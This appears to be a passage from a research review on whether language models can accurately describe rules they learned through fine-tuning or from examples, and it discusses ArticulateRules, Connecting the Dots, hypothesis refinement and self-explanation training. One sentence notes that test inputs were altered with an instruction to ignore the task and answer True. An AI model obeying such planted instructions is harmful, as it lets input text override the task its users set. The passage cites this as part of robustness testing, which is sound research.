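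Even the successful descriptions gave an incomplete list of steps and left the builder to fill in the details. Acquaviva and colleagues labelled 532 phrases from these descriptions and found that only about a third told the builder what to do. Other phrases explained what to look for in the grid, repeated an instruction in different words, or gave the builder a way to check the result. The researchers compare this to a rough sketch of a program along with conditions the finished version must meet.

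Some details are hard for a reader to fill in if a stated rule omits them. If the rule is to copy the only symmetrical figure in the grid, "Copy one of the figures" gives the action but not how to choose the figure, so a reader would have to guess.

People may also leave things out because nobody requires them to be thorough. LeGris and colleagues asked participants to write down their solutions, but accepted any relevant description of at least one complete sentence when awarding a bonus. Human descriptions collected this way are a low standard for judging models.

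The checks people add to a description can make up for a missing step. Suppose someone describes the a-b-reverse pipeline as "delete every b and reverse the string; there should be no a's or b's left". A computer that carried out only the instructions would turn "cabd" into "dac" and mark the description wrong. A person would notice the a in "dac" and realise that the a's must be deleted too.

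## Rules learned by fine-tuning

The people and models that described grid puzzles could see the examples while they wrote. With the examples available, a model can work on the same puzzle twice, once to produce the output and once to write the rule, and the two attempts may have little in common. A correct description therefore shows that the model can find the rule, but not that it used the rule to produce its outputs.

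Fine-tuning can remove this ambiguity. If a model has learned a rule from thousands of training examples, and the prompt contains only the rule's name and a question about it, a correct description has to come from what training stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, calls this *out-of-context reasoning* because the model reaches a conclusion that requires some reasoning which does not appear in the text it is working from.

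### Examples in the weights and examples in the prompt

Even without examples in the prompt, a model might recall some from its training and work out the rule when asked. *Connecting the Dots* argues that this is unlikely. GPT-3.5 generally did worse at questions about the hidden rules when given up to 200 training examples in the prompt than when fine-tuned on them. If it struggled to find a rule in examples it could read, it would probably not find one in examples it had to recall. The comparison is rough because fine-tuning used thousands of examples per question, but increasing the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little difference.

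A model that can reason in writing can also apply the learned rule to inputs of its own choice, list the results and infer the rule from the list. To rule this out, a test has to make the model state the rule immediately, before it writes any reasoning. This precaution matters more now than in 2024 because many current models reason in writing by default.

The clean test also has a drawback, because models can be worse at using what they learned in training than what they read in a prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gives the example of a model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" that then fails to answer "Who is A's son?". Models handle such reversals easily when the statement is in the prompt. A model that cannot state a fine-tuned rule may therefore have learned it, but in a form it cannot use to answer the question.

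### The first apply-then-state test

Sherburn and colleagues introduced the basic design of checking that a model applies a rule and then asking it to state the rule. In their dataset, ArticulateRules, a rule labels each five-word string True or False. The dataset has 29 kinds of rule, such as "starts with the word W" and "contains the word W and a digit", and the words change from problem to problem.

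Ordinary inputs often fit several rules. For example, an input with "dog" in lowercase fits "contains the word 'dog'" whether or not the rule is case-sensitive, and only an input with "DOG" in capitals can show which version applies. The researchers therefore also tested the models on inputs altered in 15 ways, such as translating "cat" into "gato", misspelling a word, or adding an instruction to ignore the task and answer True.

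GPT-3 labelled more than 90 percent of ordinary inputs correctly for only 5 of the 29 kinds of rule. After fine-tuning on 300 problems, it did so for 20. The researchers kept ten kinds on which it made no mistakes and trained it further on 500 problems with altered inputs. It then scored above 90 percent on both ordinary and altered inputs for all ten, which was their threshold for saying it applied the rule.

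The researchers asked for the rule in two ways, having the model either choose between two descriptions or write its own. GPT-3 wrote no correct descriptions. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on correct explanations of some kinds of rule and tested it on the kinds they had left out. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 50 percent in the two multiple-choice columns.

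| Kind of rule | Multiple choice, before training on explanations | Multiple choice, after | Own description, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains W at least k times | 77 | 97 | 0 |
| Contains W | 60 | 95 | 5 |
| Contains W and V | 84 | 95 | 0 |
| Does not contain W | 17 | 92 | 0 |
| Repeats W and contains V | 65 | 86 | 0 |
| Contains W and a digit | 68 | 76 | 15 |
| Starts with W | 32 | 74 | 0 |
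| Does not start with W | 8 | 73 | 0 |
| Ends with W | 44 | 57 | 0 |
| Contains W and V in sorted order | 81 | 50 | 40 |

Training on explanations helped GPT-3 recognise a correct description in multiple-choice questions much more than it helped the model write one. After training, GPT-3 still wrote no correct descriptions for seven of the ten kinds of rule. Its written descriptions were best for the only kind that depends on the order of two words, but this was also the only kind where training made its multiple-choice answers worse.

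ArticulateRules is not a clean test, because the prompts for explanations included 32 labelled inputs, even after fine-tuning. Sherburn and colleagues found that a person could work out every rule from 16 examples. GPT-3 therefore failed to explain rules that it could have inferred from the prompt.

GPT-4's success is hard to interpret because the model may have described the rule it was using, or it may have worked the rule out again from the examples in its prompt. The researchers did not fine-tune GPT-4 but gave it 64 examples in each prompt. On the three kinds of rule it applied best, it labelled 93 percent of the altered inputs correctly and stated the rule correctly 72 percent of the time. GPT-3 without fine-tuning scored 90 percent and 7 percent on its own best three.

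GPT-3 may also have failed because the rule it was using differed slightly from the intended one. When the researchers left one type of alteration out of its training, it often mishandled that type. It scored above 90 percent on only 3 of the 10 kinds of rule when the unfamiliar alteration was formatting, such as asterisks around a word, and on 6 when it was extra spaces inside words. The intended rule therefore described its behaviour well mainly on the types of input included in its training.

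Sherburn and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which they did not test. Fine-tuning may only have attached a classifier to the end of the network, which turns the model's final internal state into a label. The rest of the model would then have no access to the rule. They also note that their training explanations had little variety. The small model that Liu, Wan and Liu trained on 3,000 rules learned to describe types of rule that were missing from its training, so GPT-3's failure does not show that language models in general are unable to do this.

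### Near misses and invented combinations

After training on explanations, GPT-3 often named the right word but described the wrong rule:

| Correct rule | GPT-3's description | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "broke" | "broke" is in position 4 and not capitalised | Adds two conditions |
| Contains "bat" at least 3 times | Repeats "bat" and contains "bat" | Accepts two uses, and the second part is redundant |
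| Ends with "sharp" | Contains "sharp" and a noun | Loses the position and adds a noun |
| Contains "oh" and "soft" | Contains "soft" and "oh" in alphabetical order | Adds an order |
| Does not contain "suffix" | Contains "suffix" and a word starting with s | Reverses the rule and adds a redundant part |

The fourth description fails on any input where "soft" comes before "oh", because the model invented an order. The model had seen explanations of the sorted-order rule in training, so it may have reused a familiar phrase. A model trained to describe pipelines could similarly add a step that was common in its training.

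Some descriptions combined rules in new ways. One required that the input not start with "gold" and not contain "gold" anywhere else, which is equivalent to "does not contain 'gold'". This description is correct if that was the hidden rule and too strict if the rule was only "does not start with 'gold'". The paper does not give the hidden rule. Another required a certain word in position 7, although ordinary inputs had only five words.

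### Functions learned from single results

The functions experiment in *Connecting the Dots* is a cleaner test because the model is asked for the rule with no examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 learned the 19 numerical functions from 96,000 short Python programs that printed individual results. It saw each function applied to each whole number from −99 to 98 about 13 times.

With that much repetition, a model could answer the training questions by memorizing 198 results for each function, but those memorized results would not be enough to write a definition. The researchers asked the model what a named function computes and told it to reply with only a line of Python. They then ran this code on a range of inputs, so any equivalent definition counted as correct.

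GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions, but its success varied in ways that are hard to explain. It defined n − 1 correctly about 65 percent of the time, yet showed no sign of being able to define n + 5. It often answered n + 1, n + 2 or n + 3 instead, getting the operation right but the number wrong. In a separate experiment it could define n + 883, so large numbers were not the problem. The equivalent error for a string rule would be a description that has every step in the right order but says "replace a with c" instead of "replace a with b".

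The model could also work backwards from an output to an input, although it was trained only to go from input to output. The researchers think it could do this because it could already invert simple functions. A model can therefore sometimes use a fine-tuned rule in a form it wasn't trained on.

In a related experiment, the researchers trained models on two unnamed functions. Each training example applied one of the two, chosen at random, to three numbers. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. When asked to pick the two functions from a list of five, it did better than chance but still poorly. An answer counted as correct only if it included both functions and no others, so the score does not distinguish a missing function from an extra one. The two functions were alternatives rather than steps, but here too the model applied the rules well and identified them poorly.

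### Multiply, then add

Two of the 19 functions, 3n + 2 and −5n + 3, are *affine*, meaning they multiply a number by one constant and then add another. The researchers report that GPT-3.5 struggled to define them. These functions are the closest thing in the experiment to a two-step pipeline whose order matters.

When n = 4, multiplying by 3 and then adding 2 gives 12 and then 14, while the reverse order gives 6 and then 18. For −5n + 3, the correct order gives −20 and then −17, while the reverse order gives 7 and then −35.

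In general, for a function that multiplies by a and adds b, the two orders differ by

a(n + b) − (an + b) = b(a − 1)

For 3n + 2, adding before multiplying gives a result that is too high by 4 for every n, so every training example contradicts that order. In the a-b-reverse string pipeline, swapping the replacement and the deletion changes the output only for strings that contain an a, so only those examples can show that the order is wrong.

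A model could make several different mistakes in defining 3n + 2:

| Definition | Error | Result for 4 | Result for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3n + 2 | None | 14 | 32 |
| 3n | Drops the addition | 12 | 30 |
| n + 2 | Drops the multiplication | 6 | 12 |
| 3(n + 2) | Puts the steps in the wrong order | 18 | 36 |
| 3n + 1 | Adds the wrong number | 13 | 31 |

*Connecting the Dots* scores the last four alike because it only checks whether the whole definition works. It does not break down the wrong definitions of the affine functions, so it does not show whether GPT-3.5 tended to drop a step, misorder the steps or get a constant wrong. GPT-3.5's answers for n + 5 make wrong constants a plausible explanation, and an affine function has two constants.

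Running the definitions would not always reveal a wrong step order either. The misordered version 3(n + 2) is the same function as 3n + 6, which a model could also write if it had the right order but the wrong constant. A grader would have to read the code as well as check its outputs.

The researchers also tested function composition, but the model only had to apply the combined function, not define it. A program passed a number through one named function, passed the result through another and printed the final value, which the model had to predict. Order can matter in these problems. With two of the functions, tripling and adding 5, the number 4 becomes 17 if the tripling comes first and 27 if it comes second.

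This was hard for GPT-3.5 even though the program gave the order. The researchers trained it on compositions of eight of the functions, because the task was too difficult otherwise, and then tested it on the others. It beat their baseline by only 6 percent. They report accuracy by which function came first, but not how many wrong answers would have been right with the order reversed.

### Later experiments on fine-tuned rules

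No published study appears to have fine-tuned a model on the inputs and outputs of a multi-step string rule and then asked it for the steps. The nearest follow-up, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025), trained Google's Gemma 3 12B on results of one of the affine functions, 3x + 2, and tested whether the model could identify the function.

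The model could usually identify the function when researchers trained a single early layer, but could hardly identify it when they trained every layer. They suspect that training every layer made the model fit the training examples too closely. A model's failure to state a rule can therefore result from how researchers trained it, and a different method may give a different answer for the same rule.

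Wang and colleagues also found that, in a single layer, the effect of the training was mostly to add much the same list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to the model's internal state. They produced a similar effect by training such a vector directly and adding it only where the function's name appeared. They hypothesize that the model already had a representation of the function and that training linked the new name to it.

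This differs from the idea that fine-tuning attaches a classifier to the end of the network, and it would explain why a model can describe a function it has only been trained to apply. It also suggests that string pipelines may be harder to describe. A model has probably seen 3x + 2 many times in training, but is unlikely to have a ready-made representation of "replace a with b, delete every b, reverse". It might then learn to apply the pipeline without being able to describe it, or describe a more familiar rule that nearly fits. However, n + 883 is also unlikely to be familiar as a whole, and GPT-3.5 could define it. Perhaps a model can combine familiar parts, such as addition and a number, but the experiments do not show whether this extends to a sequence of steps.

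Wang and colleagues measured whether the model's top answer was correct and how strongly it preferred the correct answer to an incorrect one, so their results do not show which part of 3x + 2 it got wrong. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, scored each part of a rule separately. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices by 100 imaginary people, such as a Macbeth who was shopping for a flat. Each person gave random weights, positive or negative, to five features, such as ceiling height, and chose the option with the higher total:

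total = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here, each a is the value of a feature and each w is its weight. The training data included choices but not the weights behind them. The researchers used the models' choices on new pairs of options to estimate the weights they had learned, then asked the models for those weights in separate prompts that contained no past choices. The correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what people like does not explain the result. Further training on correct reports made the models' reports more accurate.

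This is good evidence that a model can report several parts of a learned rule without seeing examples, though not very accurately. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29 percent of the variation in the weights. But the prompt gave the model the features to weigh, so it did not have to recall them. The parts also add up to the same total in any order, so there was no step order to report.

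Other recent experiments test fine-tuned models without asking them to state a rule. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, after training to begin its answers with certain words, could predict its own first and second words, though this is a prediction of its output rather than a description of how it produces it. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that trains small models to add a constant to every sum, or to shift the answer according to which of the two numbers comes first. The software measures the models' answers, including on sums left out of training. For each rule, it also trains a control model on the same answers without the rule connecting them to the sums. A similar control for string pipelines would show how much a model can get right by memorising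 pairs.

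## Ways to get a more complete description

A description that leaves out a necessary step gives a wrong output on at least one string, so one way to improve the description is to run it on strings until it fails, then show the model the failure. Other methods change how the model reasons before it answers, or train it to describe its own behaviour.

### Proposing, testing and revising rules

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, tested the first approach, mainly with GPT-4. It works like this:

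1. The model sees the examples and proposes one or more rules.
2. A computer runs each rule on the same examples and keeps the rule that gets the most right.
3. If that rule fails on any example, the model receives the input, the expected output and the rule's output, and writes a new rule.
4. The process stops when a rule fits every example, or after a fixed number of rounds.

When the rules were in English, a model first translated them into Python without seeing the examples.

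Three of the tasks are relevant here. MiniSCAN is a small task related to SCAN in which made-up words stand for sequences of colours, and the model sees 14 examples. The list task has 250 rules for changing lists of numbers, with 8 examples each. The grid task has 130 puzzles on 5-by-5 grids, with 3 examples each. The table shows how often GPT-4 got every new input in a task right.

| Method | MiniSCAN | Lists | Grids |
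|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, no stated rule | 0% | 40% | 14% |
| One rule, no revision | 46% | 42% | 4% |
| Five rules, no revision | 70% | 52% | 9% |
| One rule per round, up to three rounds | 95% | 53% | 7% |
| Five rules per round, up to three rounds | 85% | 61% | 15% |

MiniSCAN is the closest to a pipeline because the model has to give each rule a priority to determine which applies first. The order matters because "red and blue three times" could mean red once and blue three times, or the pair three times. A correct set of rules with the wrong priorities is much like a description with misordered steps. With revision, GPT-4 nearly always got both the rules and the priorities right. However, the 100 MiniSCAN tasks reuse the same examples with different made-up words, so its 95 percent score reflects success on one set of rules, not 100.

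Proposing more rules per round lowered the MiniSCAN score from 95 to 85 percent. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the procedure sometimes picked rules that fitted the examples but worked less well on new commands.

They also found that GPT-4 often couldn't apply the rules it had written. This table shows the share of individual new outputs that were correct:

| Task | Computer runs GPT-4's rule | GPT-4 follows its own rule | GPT-4 answers from the examples |
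|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSCAN | 93% | 68% | 62% |
| Lists | 71% | 66% | 65% |
| Grids | 19% | 11% | 33% |

When GPT-4 followed its own rules on MiniSCAN, the share of commands it got right fell from 93 to 68 percent. This is a better measure of the problem than the share of tasks with every output right, which fell from 85 percent to zero, because each task had ten new commands. If its errors were independent, a model that gets 68 percent of commands right would get all ten right only about 2 percent of the time.

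On MiniSCAN, GPT-4 could state rules that it applied badly, which is the reverse of the gap in *Beyond Prediction*. The grids show the usual gap, since GPT-4 got more outputs right by answering directly than a computer did by running the rules GPT-4 had stated.

The results also show why a program, rather than the model, should test the rules. When GPT-4 had to test and apply its own rules, it solved none of the MiniSCAN tasks. Newer models are probably much better at this, but string rules are easy to run as code, so there is no reason to rely on a model.

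### A revision of the a-b-reverse rule

Suppose a model sees "bcd" → "dc", "dbcb" → "cd" and "cdb" → "dc", and proposes "delete every b, then reverse". The rule fits all three examples, so the process stops after one round, and the description still omits the replacement step. Allowing more rounds would not help, because there is no failure to report.

Adding "cabd" → "dc" exposes the error. The revisions might then go like this:

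| Round | Proposed rule | Output for "cabd" | Examples right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete every b, reverse | dac | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | Delete every b, replace every a with b, reverse | dbc | 3 of 4 |
| 3 | Replace every a with b, delete every b, reverse | dc | 4 of 4 |

After the first round, the model has evidence that the "a" should have disappeared. In the second round, it adds the replacement in the wrong place, which leaves a "b" in the output. The rule now includes every step, but the score stays at 3 of 4. The model then moves the replacement to the front. If it had proposed the first two rules together, their equal scores would have given the computer no basis for choosing between them.

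The third round could instead produce "delete every 'ab', delete every b, reverse", the wrong rule that also fits all four examples, so the process would stop there. Such patches are a risk because GPT-4 tended to keep its first rule and add an exception. In one list task, its first rule removed the value 2. Its revision removed 6 if the list had one, and otherwise removed 2.

Even a rule that needs no patch can fit the same examples as another rule but give a different output on a new input. In a published list task, the output for 76, 42, 17, 76, 17 is 76, 17. GPT-4's rule removes the last occurrence of each number, while one person's rule keeps a number only if it has appeared earlier in the list. Both rules fit the four examples that Qiu and colleagues print, but for the list 1, 2, 2, 1, GPT-4's rule gives 1, 2 and the person's gives 2, 1.

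It is therefore safer to keep several rules that fit and look for an input for which they give different outputs, as Lee and colleagues did with candidate programs.

With good test inputs, this method catches dropped steps, misordered steps and merges that change the output. It does not recover the original steps, because it accepts both the three-step version and "delete every a and every b, then reverse". Someone who needs the original steps would have to supply intermediate strings, much as Baek and colleagues supplied intermediate grids.

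The expected outputs can also come from a model instead of the pipeline. The procedure then describes that model's behaviour, including any step it regularly skips. But occasional mistakes by the model could make the description wrong. When Qiu and colleagues corrupted one of the eight examples in each list task, the share of rules solved fell from 36 to 16 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 36 to 13 percent for Anthropic's Claude 2. Asking the model for each output several times would help to distinguish its regular behaviour from occasional mistakes.

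### When longer reasoning makes a stated rule worse

A model that reasons in writing can propose and test rules by itself before it answers, but this doesn't always help. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave eight models records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games with some unusual hidden rules, and asked them to state the rules. GPT-4o judged whether each answer meant the same as the hidden rule.

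Most models stated more than 90 percent of the ordinary rules correctly. The unusual rules were harder, especially for reasoning models. For example, one chess piece moved any number of squares in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stated this rule correctly 55 to 65 percent of the time, while the reasoning models did so less than 25 percent of the time.

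The models in these comparisons also differ in other ways. For example, the DeepSeek reasoning model was a 32-billion-parameter version, far smaller than DeepSeek-V3. The size difference may account for part of the gap.

Four of the six unusual chess rules combine two movements, so a model can leave one out or merge them when it states the rule. But the game barely tests whether models get the order right. The records show only where a piece starts and ends, and two fixed movements lead to the same square in either order unless another piece or the edge of the board blocks one of them.

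Jin and colleagues had two people classify the errors in the written reasoning of three models. The table shows the range across those models for chess.

| Type of error | Share of failures | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Needless arithmetic | 47–52% | Any square within a distance of about 8 |
| Overgeneralizing | 22–26% | 3 or 4 squares in any direction, instead of 3 squares and then 1 down |
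| Inventing a rule | 14–17% | A flexible path that mixes directions |
| Pursuing an irrelevant question | 4–6% | Whether a square's coordinates add up to a prime number |
| Misstating the conclusion | 1–7% | A vertical shift instead of a diagonal one |

The overgeneralizing example is a harmful merge because it replaces two movements with a single distance. In the last example, the reasoning correctly described a straight move followed by one diagonal step, but the final answer replaced the diagonal step with a vertical one.

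This last mistake is harder to detect than it looks, because the misstated rule allows the same destinations as the rule in the model's reasoning whenever the first movement is horizontal and nothing blocks the way. In the model's reasoning, the piece goes three squares right from c3 to f3, then diagonally to g4. The misstated rule also allows a move to g4, by going four squares right and one up. A vertical first movement can distinguish the two rules. Moving three squares up from c3 and one diagonally to the right leads to d7, which the misstated rule does not allow.

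To explain why long reasoning can hurt, Jin and colleagues treat it as a series of corrections to a guess:

new error = (1 − γα) × old error − γ × noise

Here, γ is how much the model changes its guess at each step, and α is how well the step addresses the remaining error. An α of 1 is ideal, 0 means the step is irrelevant, and a negative value means it is misleading. The paper concludes that the expected squared error always falls at first and then rises, so there is a best length for the reasoning.

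That conclusion doesn't follow if γ, α and the amount of noise stay the same. The formula then gives

new squared error = (1 − γα)² × old squared error + γ²σ²

on average, where σ² measures the noise. With γ = 0.5, α = 0.8, σ² = 1 and an initial squared error of 4, the next values are 1.69, 0.86 and 0.56. They keep falling towards 0.39 and never rise. Extra reasoning eventually stops helping, but it does no harm. The error can rise after an initial fall if later steps are noisier or mislead the model. The formula therefore supports a narrower claim, that long reasoning hurts when it goes off course. The errors in the chess games fit this, since about half came from calculations that had nothing to do with the rule.

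Jin and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt. The first made the model list the pieces or cards, propose rules and check them against the record. The second guided it to reason without arithmetic, and the third limited it to 1,000 tokens. Using all three usually worked best and raised accuracy on several of the unusual chess and dice rules by 20 to 40 percent. The reasoning models then did better than the ordinary ones in most games.

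The checking step can catch a missing movement if the record includes a move that reveals it. The token limit brought only moderate gains, so how the reasoning is organised seems to matter more than how long it is. The advice against arithmetic is specific to these games and doesn't always fit even there, because one hidden dice rule depends on whether the total is prime.

On the string problems in *PBEBench*, by contrast, Qwen3-32B solved far more with written reasoning than without it. This comparison is cleaner because it uses the same model both times. The string problems also favour reasoning because a model can check a list of replacements exactly, letter by letter, and *PBEBench* accepts any list that reproduces the outputs, while the chess task requires the hidden rule itself. Longer reasoning is therefore likely to help with string pipelines if the model uses it to run its proposed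 steps on the examples.

### Training models on facts about themselves

Liu, Wan and Liu trained a model to state rules by showing it the correct ones. Another approach is to train a model on descriptions of what a model actually does, whether or not it is right. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used three kinds of question:

- What kind of text activates a particular pattern in the model's internal state?
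- How would the output change if part of the internal state came from a different sentence? For example, the researchers might take part of the state for "Rome is the capital of" and insert it while the model processes "Paris is the capital of".
- How would the answer to a multiple-choice question change without a hint such as "The answer is B"?

The researchers found the answers by experimenting on a target model. They then trained a copy of that model to give these answers, and trained other models on the same answers for comparison. For the second and third questions, the table shows how often each model exactly described the outcome, with Qwen3-8B as the target.

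| Change | Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing part of the internal state | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| Removing the hint | 83% | 58% | 9% |

For the first question, the target was Llama-3.1-8B. A judging model gave a trained copy of the target 76 points out of 100, compared with 70 for Qwen3-8B and 40 for an untrained Llama. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B reached 74 at best. Close relatives of the target did as well as the copy, so the advantage seems to come from a similar internal structure.

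The copy describes the original model, which stays fixed, rather than the model the copy becomes through training. None of the questions concerned a rule with several steps. The question about the hint is the most relevant because it concerns whether one part of the input affected the answer, the kind of fact an incomplete description omits.

### Learning only the form of a description

With such training, a model may learn what good descriptions usually look like without basing its descriptions on its own behaviour. After training on many three-step descriptions, for example, it might list three plausible steps even for a pipeline where it skips one. The alphabetical order that GPT-3 invented in the experiment by Sherburn and colleagues may be an error of this kind.

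Li and colleagues reply mainly by comparing models. Qwen and Llama each described themselves better than the other model described them, whereas another capable model should have learned to give the descriptions just as well if their form were enough. Llama was right about the effect of removing a hint from its own questions 64 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for Qwen, although Qwen was generally better at this task. The researchers also tested a method that reused the description of the most similar internal pattern in the training data. It scored 59 points, compared with 76 for the trained copy, so the copy was not simply repeating memorised descriptions.

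Another of their results weakens this reply. In the task about replacing part of the internal state, they also trained a copy of Qwen without showing it the replacement. Accuracy fell only from 64 to 60 percent, so most of the copy's correct answers did not require information about the replacement. This copy still did better than Llama, which was given that information, so it may have used some knowledge of how Qwen responds to the text.

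*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) separates the two possibilities more directly. Training a model on descriptions of its behaviour also changes that behaviour, so some of the descriptions become out of date. A model that had only learned the descriptions would keep giving the old ones, while a model that bases its descriptions on its current behaviour would give new ones.

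One study trained Qwen3-8B to say whether and how its response would change without a cue. The cue was a hint in a multiple-choice question, a system prompt that affected its judgement of a moral dilemma, or a statement about the user's role that might affect whether it refused a request. All the training descriptions were based on the model's original behaviour. The training also penalised changes in behaviour, which reduced but did not eliminate them.

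In the task with hints, the model's descriptions matched its current behaviour 88 percent of the time and its original behaviour about 79 percent. Where the two behaviours differed, it described its current behaviour in 79 percent of cases for hints, 82 percent for moral judgements and 63 percent for refusals. Without the penalty, its behaviour changed more and its descriptions fitted the original behaviour better.

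Guo and colleagues checked whether the new behaviour was just easier to describe. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen on descriptions of the behaviour, and the copy matched those descriptions about 79 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the model describing itself.

In another test, they taught the model answers to nonsense questions without giving it descriptions of how it answered them. The model correctly described the effect of a hint for 91 percent of these questions and for 80 percent of new nonsense questions. A model that had learned the descriptions but not the nonsense answers predicted this behaviour only at chance level.

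The researchers also copied parts of the internal state from one question to another and measured how this shifted the model's answer and its description. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the untrained model. This suggests that the model trained with the penalty used much of the same information for its answer and its description. The pattern was less clear for the answer the model gave without the hint, where the two shifts were related in only one of the two directions of copying.

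This is a stronger reply to the objection than a comparison between models, but researchers don't yet know exactly when the effect occurs. Guo and colleagues propose that the training descriptions must stay close to the model's current behaviour. When they directly controlled how often the two agreed, the effect appeared at 70 percent agreement and disappeared at 60 percent. But faster training made the model drift further from the descriptions and also strengthened the effect, which their proposal does not explain.

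They also didn't test multi-step rules. Each question involved a single cue, and the answer always followed the same template. To answer, a model only has to predict what it would say if that one input didn't contain the cue. To describe a pipeline, it has to work out steps that apply to every input.

The training data would also need to be chosen carefully. Guo and colleagues note that if a cue almost never changes the response, a model can do well by always predicting no change. The a-b-reverse pipeline would have the same problem if few of the training strings contained an a.

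A similar approach could test the objection on pipelines. Researchers could look for pipelines where a model consistently skips a step, train it to describe its behaviour accurately on some of them, and ask it about the rest. If the model turns "cabd" into "dac" and treats other strings the same way, the right answer is "delete every b, then reverse". A model that had learned only the usual form would probably add a third step. Training it on the correct pipelines instead might improve its descriptions of the rule, but would also teach it to report a replacement it does not make.
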